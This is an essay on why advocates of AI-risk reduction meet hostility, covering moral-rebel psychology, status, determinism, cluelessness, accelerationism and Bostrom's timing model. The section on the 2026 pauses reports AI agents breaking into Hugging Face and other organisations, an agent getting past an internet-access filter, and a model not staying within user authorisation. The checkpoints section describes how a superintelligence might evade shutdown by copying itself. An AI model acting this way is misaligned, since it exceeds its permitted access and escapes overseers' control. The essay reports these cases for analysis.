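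FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, but this may be the same experiment as the first. It comes from a collection of student projects at Stanford, and Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, note that four of those projects were also part of the 2015 effort.

### Meat eaters and vegetarians

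Do-gooder derogation is the tendency to disparage people whose moral conduct seems to reproach one's own. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) looked for it in meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians, and directly measured how much reproach the meat eaters expected from vegetarians.

In one study, 47 students who ate meat wrote down the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than meat eaters, by 0.32 points, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves as more moral by 2.89 points. When students expected a larger gap, their words tended to be more negative (the correlation between the expected gap and how positive the words were was −0.52).

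That correlation could also arise because people who already dislike vegetarians assume they are smug. In the second study, Minson and Monin therefore varied the order of the questions for 255 students. Expecting reproach had a small effect. Students who first considered what vegetarians would think of them then rated vegetarians at 3.79, compared with 3.62 for the other students, on a seven-point scale where higher was worse.

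In a follow-up, meat eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. They guessed that vegetarians would rate meat eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual average was −0.33.

Two later papers tested how much the do-gooder's motive matters. In *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept* (2013), people who had just tasted a sausage disliked someone who refused it for moral reasons more than someone who refused it for other reasons. In *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (2018), Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen told people about shops that sell groceries without packaging. They asked half of them to sign and share a petition for more such shops, and excluded anyone who agreed. The remaining participants read a post by "Tim", who had signed either to help the environment or to save money. Those who had declined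 to sign liked the environmentalist Tim less than the thrifty one (4.41 compared with 5.08 out of 7), while those who had not been asked liked the environmentalist more (5.65 compared with 4.98).

The 214 participants came through Facebook contacts, so the exact figures mean little. But the reversal fits the rebel experiments, in which people resented a principled person mainly if they had faced the same choice and taken the easier option.

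### Guilt about AI

No published study seems to have tested do-gooder derogation towards people who warn about AI. A researcher could adapt the vegetarian study by asking AI engineers to rate safety campaigners. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would first say how they think the campaigners view them.

If the effect does carry over, it should be strongest among people who build the systems and people who share the worry but have decided to do nothing about it. Jacob Coxon was close to a textbook moral rebel when he resigned from Anthropic, because he gave up work that his colleagues continued to do and accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. Some former employees of AI companies laughed at the warnings, but several people who still worked at the companies backed him in public, which is not what one would expect from the experiments.

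Guilt also explains little of the hostility from critics who think the danger is imaginary. A vegetarian can make meat eaters uncomfortable by applying a standard most of them share, that cruelty to animals is bad. But someone who believes superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to feel guilty about ignoring it.

People can also resent generosity for other reasons. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of helping others, describes laboratory games in which a persistent minority of players spend their own money to fine those who cooperate.

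### The meteorite remark

Many critics say they dislike the advocates because they find them arrogant. The remark that caused the most trouble was Yudkowsky's answer to a reader who asked what would happen to his research if a meteorite killed him. He said that Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Another colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would be responsible for "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could do that.

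A mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose quoted this remark in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. The student thought listeners would take it to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's. Even if that were true, they could not check it, so the student expected them to suspect him of chasing status. Their dislike would spread from him to his cause, and other people would then stay away from the subject to avoid being associated with him.

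The student had met many smart people who did not find Yudkowsky credible, and believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. The student concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by making such claims, and that donors should withhold their money until the Institute made its staff more careful. The advocates could not easily dismiss this charge, because the student was judging them by their own standard, the effect of their actions on the risk.

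A few days later, the same student posted *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, which was more about judgement than public relations. People who are sure they are exceptionally important have less reason to look for their mistakes, and their admirers are unlikely to point them out. A commenter on the first post wrote that nobody should expect one person to solve such a hard problem. Even Einstein, who had a record of comparable discoveries, never found his unified theory of physics.

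#### How the Institute's side replied

The student said that Carl Shulman, who wrote about AI risk and supported the Institute, agreed that it had put some people off but thought it had increased interest in existential risk overall. The student understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of much use. If that was his view, it was a bad answer, because most people who say that the planet's safety depends on them are wrong, and it is quite rational to be suspicious of them.

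Yudkowsky had better grounds for complaint. In the argument that followed, the student put Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in creating Friendly AI at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky asked what the student thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't. The figure was absurdly low. About seven billion people were alive, so if just one of them would play that role, a random person's chance was one in seven billion. The student was giving one of the few people working on the problem less than seven times that chance.

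The field's small size at the time also makes the meteorite remark less grand than it sounds. Another commenter observed that too few people understood the problem or had thought seriously about it to make up a field. When only a handful of people are trying to do something, one of them may know of no suitable replacement, even if that person is no genius. The remark would be much harder to defend in 2026, when thousands of people know the arguments and AI companies employ their own safety researchers.

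Nobody has measured whether the advocates' manner repelled more useful people than it attracted. The student relied on a circle of acquaintances, and people who lose interest in a subject rarely say so. There are also anecdotes of useful people getting involved. A reader of O'Neil's blog wrote in 2013 that two of his school friends, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been on the American team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had become committed members of LessWrong. Both later became prominent AI safety researchers. The reader called LessWrong "definitely a cult" but was glad that some group was thinking about these things.

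In 2014 the student added a note to the first post, writing that the concerns had been legitimate but less significant than they had seemed, because the post relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The student also wrote that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI at that time.

### "So You Want to Save the World"

Cathy O'Neil, who later wrote the article that angered Scott Alexander, objected to the Institute's appeal for money. In *Singularity Institute and Google*, she quoted *So You Want to Save the World* by Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser wrote that most readers could help best by donating to an organisation such as his, and that they could do more good as a "philanthropic banker" than as a charity worker or researcher.

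O'Neil thought this last sentence revealed a "creepy elitism". She had known nerds all her life and was used to some of them wanting intelligence to be more than an advantage at school and work. In her view, this ideology made them want much more, including immortality and "the feeling of being chosen". She also worried about what they would do, because she predicts people's behavior from their incentives and these people had close ties to Google, a powerful company in a nearly unregulated industry. She wanted to know what they were planning for everyone else.

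One of O'Neil's readers, Patrick, who knew some of the people involved, replied that asking for money for a cause one considers very important is not a warning sign, and that the Institute's staff had a standard of living somewhere between that of the average mathematics student and the average Bay Area programmer. This is a fair answer to a suspicion of greed, but O'Neil had accused them of wanting to be important, and people who live modestly can want that too.

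The sentence about bankers is less elitist than she made it sound, since it ranks a donor above the researchers who receive the money. But it does rank people by how much good they do, and charity workers will notice that they rank below bankers who donate.

### A life with one aim

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf gives a reason to find people who claim a large moral task unattractive even if they are right. She wrote that she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints, meaning people whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all their time fighting hunger has none left to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. They would also have to avoid some kinds of humour, such as cynical jokes, which require being resigned to faults that a saint ought to be trying to correct.

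Concert pianists and Olympic swimmers may give up just as much, yet people admire them for it. Wolf answered that a person with a passion for swimming simply wants to swim more than they want other things, while a person who wants to be as moral as possible gives that desire authority over the others and can keep an interest only if it serves the moral aim. She concluded that a person can be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral, and that we should not judge a life by morality alone.

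At least for strict utilitarians, following Bostrom's advice to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" would mean living this kind of life. If an hour of work might save lives in expectation, spending that hour on oboe practice means giving up the chance to save them. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still not want to live that way or spend time with anyone who did.

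Robert Adams, another philosopher, replied in 1984 that real saints such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi were far from dull. Not all advocates resemble Wolf's saint, either. Yudkowsky spent years writing a very long Harry Potter story, though he also meant it to teach readers to reason better, and Wolf thought a saint would need that kind of justification.

Her argument is about which lives are worth wanting. Under it, people may keep some of their time for themselves, but it isn't a reason to consider the task less important or to excuse someone who does nothing.

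### Claiming more status than one has earned

Yudkowsky attributes the hostility to an instinct to slap down anyone who claims more status than they seem to have earned. He argues that many people have this instinct in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), his book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than experts and institutions. In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue he published with the book, a character called Pat Modesto is indignant that Yudkowsky expects his Harry Potter story to become one of the most popular ever written. Pat is much less interested in Yudkowsky's reasons than in what gives him the right to think so. Yudkowsky believes that people like Pat are enforcing a rule about status while presenting it as a rule about evidence.

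The student had proposed nearly the same psychological explanation seven years earlier, writing that humans are "very strongly wired" to suspect people of seeking too much status. The student concluded that advocates should be more careful about what they say, while Yudkowsky concluded that people with good reasons should stop waiting for permission.

Status explains O'Neil's reaction better than guilt does, because she was complaining about people who thought themselves chosen. Status could also explain why observers who liked the rebel in the detective experiment might dislike Yudkowsky, since the rebel only refused to do something and claimed no special ability. But this is a guess, because the experiments did not vary how much status the rebel claimed.

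Advocates can also misuse the theory by treating every question about their qualifications as an attack on their status. Such questions are often sincere requests for evidence, as when a patient asks where a surgeon trained, and advocates who take them all as attacks will learn nothing from the good ones. The Harry Potter story became extremely popular, but Yudkowsky already knew that when he wrote the dialogue. A fair test of his confidence would also include projects he expected to succeed that failed.

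### What arrogance is evidence of

The main reply to the charge of arrogance is that a task's importance doesn't depend on whether the people who take it up are modest. Patrick argued on O'Neil's blog that cranks often send mathematicians claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but this is no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. Likewise, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous if the first person to warn about it had been vain.

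The comparison is less helpful for the advocates' plans, because nobody can fully test a plan for aligning a superintelligence before one exists, whereas mathematicians can check a crank's proof line by line. A donor therefore has to rely partly on the planners' judgement, and overconfidence is direct evidence of poor judgement.

This evidence bears mostly on the last figure in the estimate from the early talk in support of the Singularity Institute, the 30 per cent credit for current work. Arrogance is most likely to inflate that figure because it measures the importance of the speaker's own side. The first two figures, for the arrival of AI and for the danger if it had no safeguards, together give a 64 per cent chance of a catastrophe without safeguards. If the last figure is ten times too high, the chance that current work saves humanity falls from 7.7 per cent to less than 0.8 per cent,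 but the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards is still 64 per cent.

A donor who finds the Institute arrogant therefore has a good reason to give it less money, but not a good reason to worry less about AI. If anything, the donor should look for someone more reliable to fund.

This separation works only for people who can judge the danger for themselves. Someone who has only the speaker's word for the first two figures should discount them too, since people who overrate their own importance may also be too sure about everything else. Yudkowsky once gave a 90 per cent chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, a forecast about technology rather than himself, and later disowned it.

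## The claim that the outcome cannot, or need not, be steered

Even a modest, trustworthy advocate would be wasting their time if nothing anyone did could improve the outcome. Some people believe this because competition seems to make the path to superintelligence inevitable, and others because they think nobody can foresee whether an action will help or harm in the long run. More optimistic people expect plenty of chances to step in later, or think AI will do so much good that everyone should hurry. All of them would advise advocates to stop, but their reasons conflict, since anyone who is angry with advocates for delaying AI must believe that advocates can delay it.

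### Technology and competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on it and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he said that history does not look like the sum of what everybody tries to do. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War in less than a decade and returned to their earlier paths of economic growth. Dafoe thinks people who push in one direction often meet an opposing force.

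Between the 1960s and the 1980s, scholars such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Later historians and sociologists studied how people designed particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found rival visions, dead ends and ordinary human decisions. They thought so little of determinism that the word became an insult. Dafoe believes that each group was right at its own scale, because individual choices explain a lot about one machine but don't explain a trend that lasts for centuries.

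Dafoe thinks competition explains such trends. People can ignore a new technology until a rival uses it to get ahead, and then they must adopt it too or lose ground. An old argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

The race argument applies this claim to AI. If one company stops, its customers and engineers go to the others, and superintelligence arrives anyway. Vinge warned in 1993 that a country that stops falls behind in trade and war. Everyone might prefer that they all slow down, but nobody gains by slowing down alone. Some advocates conclude that careful people should stay in the race and try to win it.

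Whether they are right depends on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose a careful company would build a superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, its only rival would build one with a 20 per cent risk, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 15 per cent if the careful company stays and 20 per cent if it leaves. But if its presence makes both companies rush and doubles the risk from each, staying raises the overall risk to 30 per cent.

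Dafoe himself is not a fatalist. He wants people who hope to shape history to know which pressures are too strong to resist, so that they can work where their efforts will last. He joined DeepMind because he thinks the ideas and character of the few people in the room matter a lot at decisive moments. This belief is convenient for someone who advises the head of a company in the AI race, but he is also one of the scholars more sympathetic to determinism, and he still thinks individuals can make a difference.

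### When restraint holds

For years, many people who feared AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this odd because the same people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to try to persuade a large number of people to hold back.

Grace also denied that economic pressure makes every valuable technology inevitable. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concerns about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

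In her view, people who think about AI tend to treat any force above zero as infinitely strong. A law may stop some dangerous projects even if it misses others, and a temporary delay may still be long enough to matter. She adds that a superintelligence likely to destroy the world would be useless to its makers, so nobody who understood this would want to build one. If she is right, much of the race comes from disagreement about the danger, and evidence could slow it.

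These examples show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because Grace chose technologies that people had held back. Two of them turned out very differently.

People have largely refrained from editing the genes of human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace points out that many countries have barely pursued this technology, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

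Restraint failed for biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme.

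Dafoe's theory fits both cases. A country would have to wait twenty years for an edited child to give it any advantage, so a government that holds back loses little. A secret weapon might decide a war, and without inspections no government could be sure its enemies had given theirs up. AI brings in money at once and has obvious military uses, so it is more like the weapons. But the largest AI systems need enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

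### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading AI developers did slow down in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

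Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

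OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces this pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

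Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised.

These decisions are good evidence against the strongest form of determinism. OpenAI had rivals, investors and a finished or nearly finished product, and it still held the product back. It was probably acting partly to protect itself, since a model that breaks into other people's computers is a legal and commercial liability, but that also means competition doesn't always reward speed.

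The pauses are much weaker evidence that a whole industry could slow down. Each company stopped after failures in its own systems, while a general pause would require companies to stop because of a danger that some of them don't believe in. Their rivals also didn't have to wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. On 30 September, 9to5Google reported another release in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

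As the race argument predicts, Anthropic also dropped a promise in February to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Within days Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he had just delayed a Meta model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

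### Not knowing what will help

People who can slow AI down still need to know whether they should. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and people who help a stranger today are in the same position, because even a small kindness may change who is born centuries later. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad on balance.

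The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that cases like the bandit's are less troubling than they look, because sparing the woman is as likely to lead to a tyrant as killing her. These unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so the bandit can base his decision on the effects he can foresee. Greaves was more worried about what she called complex cluelessness, in which people have definite reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them.

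Attempts to influence the Singularity often fit this description. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may prevent a disaster, but it also makes them more useful, which attracts more investment. A campaign for a pause might buy time for safety work, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or the push for one, could do harm. For example, it could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance, move the work into military projects, or discredit the people who gave the warning if no catastrophe followed. Yudkowsky has gone from trying to hasten the Singularity to trying to stop it, which shows how hard it is to choose the right direction.

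A range of probabilities can represent complex cluelessness. Suppose a campaign will either lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point or raise it by one. If each result is exactly 50 per cent likely, the expected effect is zero, and any small extra benefit is enough to justify the campaign. But suppose the evidence supports every probability of success from 40 to 60 per cent equally well. The expected effect could then be anything from raising the risk by 0.2 points to lowering it by 0.2. Even if the campaign also brought a guaranteed reduction of 0.1 points, the range would still include both harm and benefit, so the calculation would not determine whether to go ahead.

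Some philosophers reply that people should act on their single best estimate, as they do in the rest of life. This gives an answer, but the answer is nearly arbitrary when the estimate is.

Advocates can more usefully reply that cluelessness is not a reason to prefer doing nothing, since inaction also has unknown long-run effects. It is not a reason to prefer ordinary charity either. Greaves thought donations to effective charities were a real example of the problem, because saving children's lives also affects the size of future populations, and nobody knows whether that is good or bad in the long run. In a later talk, *Evidence, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2020), she was sympathetic to the idea that donors should look for actions whose long-run effects are easier to predict, such as reducing extinction risk.

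It's much easier to know that extinction would be permanent than to know which campaign makes it less likely, so this reply supports the goal more than it supports any particular plan. But some plans work through a few visible steps. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, found that it did not stay within its limits, and shelved its release. Nobody can say how that decision will affect the year 3000, but people who only want to protect those alive now need to predict effects over just a few decades, although that is also hard.

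### Waiting for a later chance

Some people accept that AI could become dangerous but see no need to act yet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their reasoning from articles and interviews and calls it the checkpoints argument. Its proponents hold that before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down when it became a threat. They conclude that people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at any of these checkpoints.

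The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2023 Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and chips, just as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from malicious use.

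Swoboda and colleagues think that any checkpoint after superintelligence arrives comes too late. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They argue that a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, and would not need people to give it weapons or resources. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

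Much of the argument that people cannot steer the outcome follows from the definition of superintelligence. A machine far better than people at everything, including outwitting them, will probably outwit them. The argument is weaker for systems that are very good at some things and poor at others. Several generations of these may come first, and people might catch and correct one that misbehaved.

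Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but they doubt that people would use it. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but new abilities often surprise them and they understand little about how their models work. They would then have to agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, and none did. The pauses of 2026 make this pessimism a little less convincing, since two laboratories stopped when they saw dangerous behaviour. But they did not agree on a common pause, and they stopped after something had gone wrong.

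Multiple checkpoints also offer less protection when they can fail for the same reason. If there were five checkpoints, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing to prevent a disaster, and the failures were independent, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. But the same commercial pressure and ignorance of how the systems work could make people miss every one. If the first failure guaranteed the rest, all five would fail 50 per cent of the time.

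Schmidt's question about noticing now has a partial answer. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. People noticed and were able to respond, but a week late, and the agents were not superintelligent.

Even if the checkpoints are real, they do not justify indifference. Someone has to design the tests, decide which results should stop a release, and make sure companies can't ignore them. Anyone who relies on future checkpoints is relying on the advocates, or someone else, to do this work.

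### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists think that AI should arrive as fast as possible and that slowing it down does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made a well-known case for this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that technology is the main source of growth and human welfare, and that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. If people hold AI back, he argued, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the ideas he thought had demoralised society for sixty years.

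Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, since a cure that arrives a year late can't help those who died during that year. A campaigner who counts the victims of AI has to count those deaths too. But the manifesto contains no estimate of how many people AI would save or how likely it is to kill everyone. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published earlier that year, Andreessen had argued that AI is not alive and has no goals that would make it want to kill people. If the risk of extinction were zero, the case for speed would be easy to make. His opponents think it is not zero, so their disagreement with him is mostly factual.

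### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose that AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so about that many would die during a one-year delay. If AI instead killed everyone, 8.2 billion people would die, about 137 times as many. The delay would therefore save more of the people now alive than would die during it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion).

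The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI at once ends all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, so its cures arrive only 80% of the time | 0.59 points |
| AI can prevent only half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| Years of life count instead of deaths: AI's cures add 10 years each, and extinction takes 40 | 0.18 points |
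| Future people count too, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake | less than 0.000001 points |

It makes little difference if the cures take years to reach everyone, because a one-year delay moves every stage of their rollout back by a year. The initial risk from AI matters much more. The delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by 0.73 percentage points, which is about 4 per cent of the risk if it starts at 20 per cent, but almost three-quarters of it if it starts at 1 per cent. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree entirely about the value of life and the usefulness of safety research.

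The last row explains how Bostrom could argue for extreme patience in "Astronomical Waste" and for much more haste in 2026. In the later paper he considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch it now or never, launching now raises average life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

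Few advocates want to wait forever, and even MIRI asks for a halt only until someone has solved alignment. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as p(m₀ + r) is greater than m₀ − m₁, where p is the risk of extinction at launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the left side is about 0.026 and the right side 0.024. A short wait is then worthwhile, but only until the falling risk makes the two sides equal.

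The next table gives the best delay in three situations, with each row adding an assumption to those above it. The delays come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online with a warning not to fixate on specific numbers.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | none | 9.4 years |
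| People care 3% less about each later year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life with superintelligence is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less to someone who will already live a long time | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

With a 50 per cent risk and very slow progress on safety, changing one assumption about how much people value the future changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The results vary less when safety work is effective. In the right-hand column, the best plan is always to wait between about seven and eleven years.

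One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that one in forty of them dies each year, which would be 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the population. The actual rate is lower because many people are young and most of their deaths are decades away. Using it in his formula raises the best delay for the top left case from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still a matter of years.

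People's interests also conflict, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system, but someone who is 90 or gravely ill doesn't. Bostrom adds that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best date is probably earlier still. But some old people would rather wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

In his reply to Bostrom's paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries less about dying of natural causes before superintelligence arrives than about dying in an AI apocalypse before he is 65. His objection is strongest against anyone who uses Bostrom's model to defend the current race, because the calculations assume that somebody can choose the launch date and that waiting makes AI safer. Bostrom says the calculations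 alone don't support any particular policy.

He tentatively advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing before they deploy it widely, because they can learn much more from testing the real system than from guessing about it beforehand. He prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead to pause, since such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He is warier of a government ban, which could drive the work into the military or last too long, and of a global ban, which might become permanent.

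This plan requires developers to pause just when they have the most to gain from continuing. They would also need a big enough lead, and Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. In his model, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic completed in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks.

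## The objection that long-run worries distract from present harms

Unlike accelerationists, who want the advocates to stop slowing AI down, some critics would welcome limits on the industry and complain that the advocates make these harder to achieve. The public, newspapers and governments can deal with only so many problems at once. These critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from harms AI is already causing, such as worker exploitation, surveillance and biased hiring software.

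In October 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Prospect published an essay that states the objection in its current form. It blames AI for low-quality material all over the internet, the theft of creative work, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs. It also raises concerns about the power that an infatuated society gives to an industry that cares less and less about privacy or democracy. None of these problems depends on AI becoming able to kill everyone, and well-informed people had been asking for regulation for years. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the essay that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" lose sight of who really has power.

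The essay also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that these reporters tend to believe people from the AI industry, whether they predict paradise or doom, and pay little attention to critics outside it. This is a fair point about the coverage of Coxon. He knew a lot about training models, but a labour lawyer would know more about what automated hiring does to job applicants.

Extinction also makes a better story than present harms do. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories, which make the dangers of human-level AI "a very easy thing to talk about". The academic added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

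### How much attention a risk deserves

People who think the risk of extinction is zero don't need this objection, because attention to an imaginary danger is wasted even if it distracts from nothing else. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes close to this position. It says that none of the steps towards a catastrophe had appeared by 2025, and calls the idea an "ideological distraction". Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could just as easily complain that other issues distract from extinction. The objection is most useful to people in between, who take the risk seriously but think it gets more than its share of attention.

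In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. He argued that the editors would have to be almost certain of their view to dismiss the danger, and he saw no sign that they had the expertise for that.

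Price is right that extinction deserves attention even if its probability is low. His principle is less helpful for deciding how much attention it deserves. He recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk, but a government with a fixed budget still has to divide the money between them.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate, or at least profitable. Bender has written that "AI doomerism" is also hype, because it presents the software as amazing enough to take over the world. She told the BBC in May 2026 that companies warn about humanity's future to say "look over here" and draw attention away from the environmental damage and exploitation of workers behind their products, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Nature's editorial similarly compared the warnings to "a magician's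 sleight of hand" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings about long-run AI risk caused the investment in generative AI. Funding rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and investors could try it for themselves.

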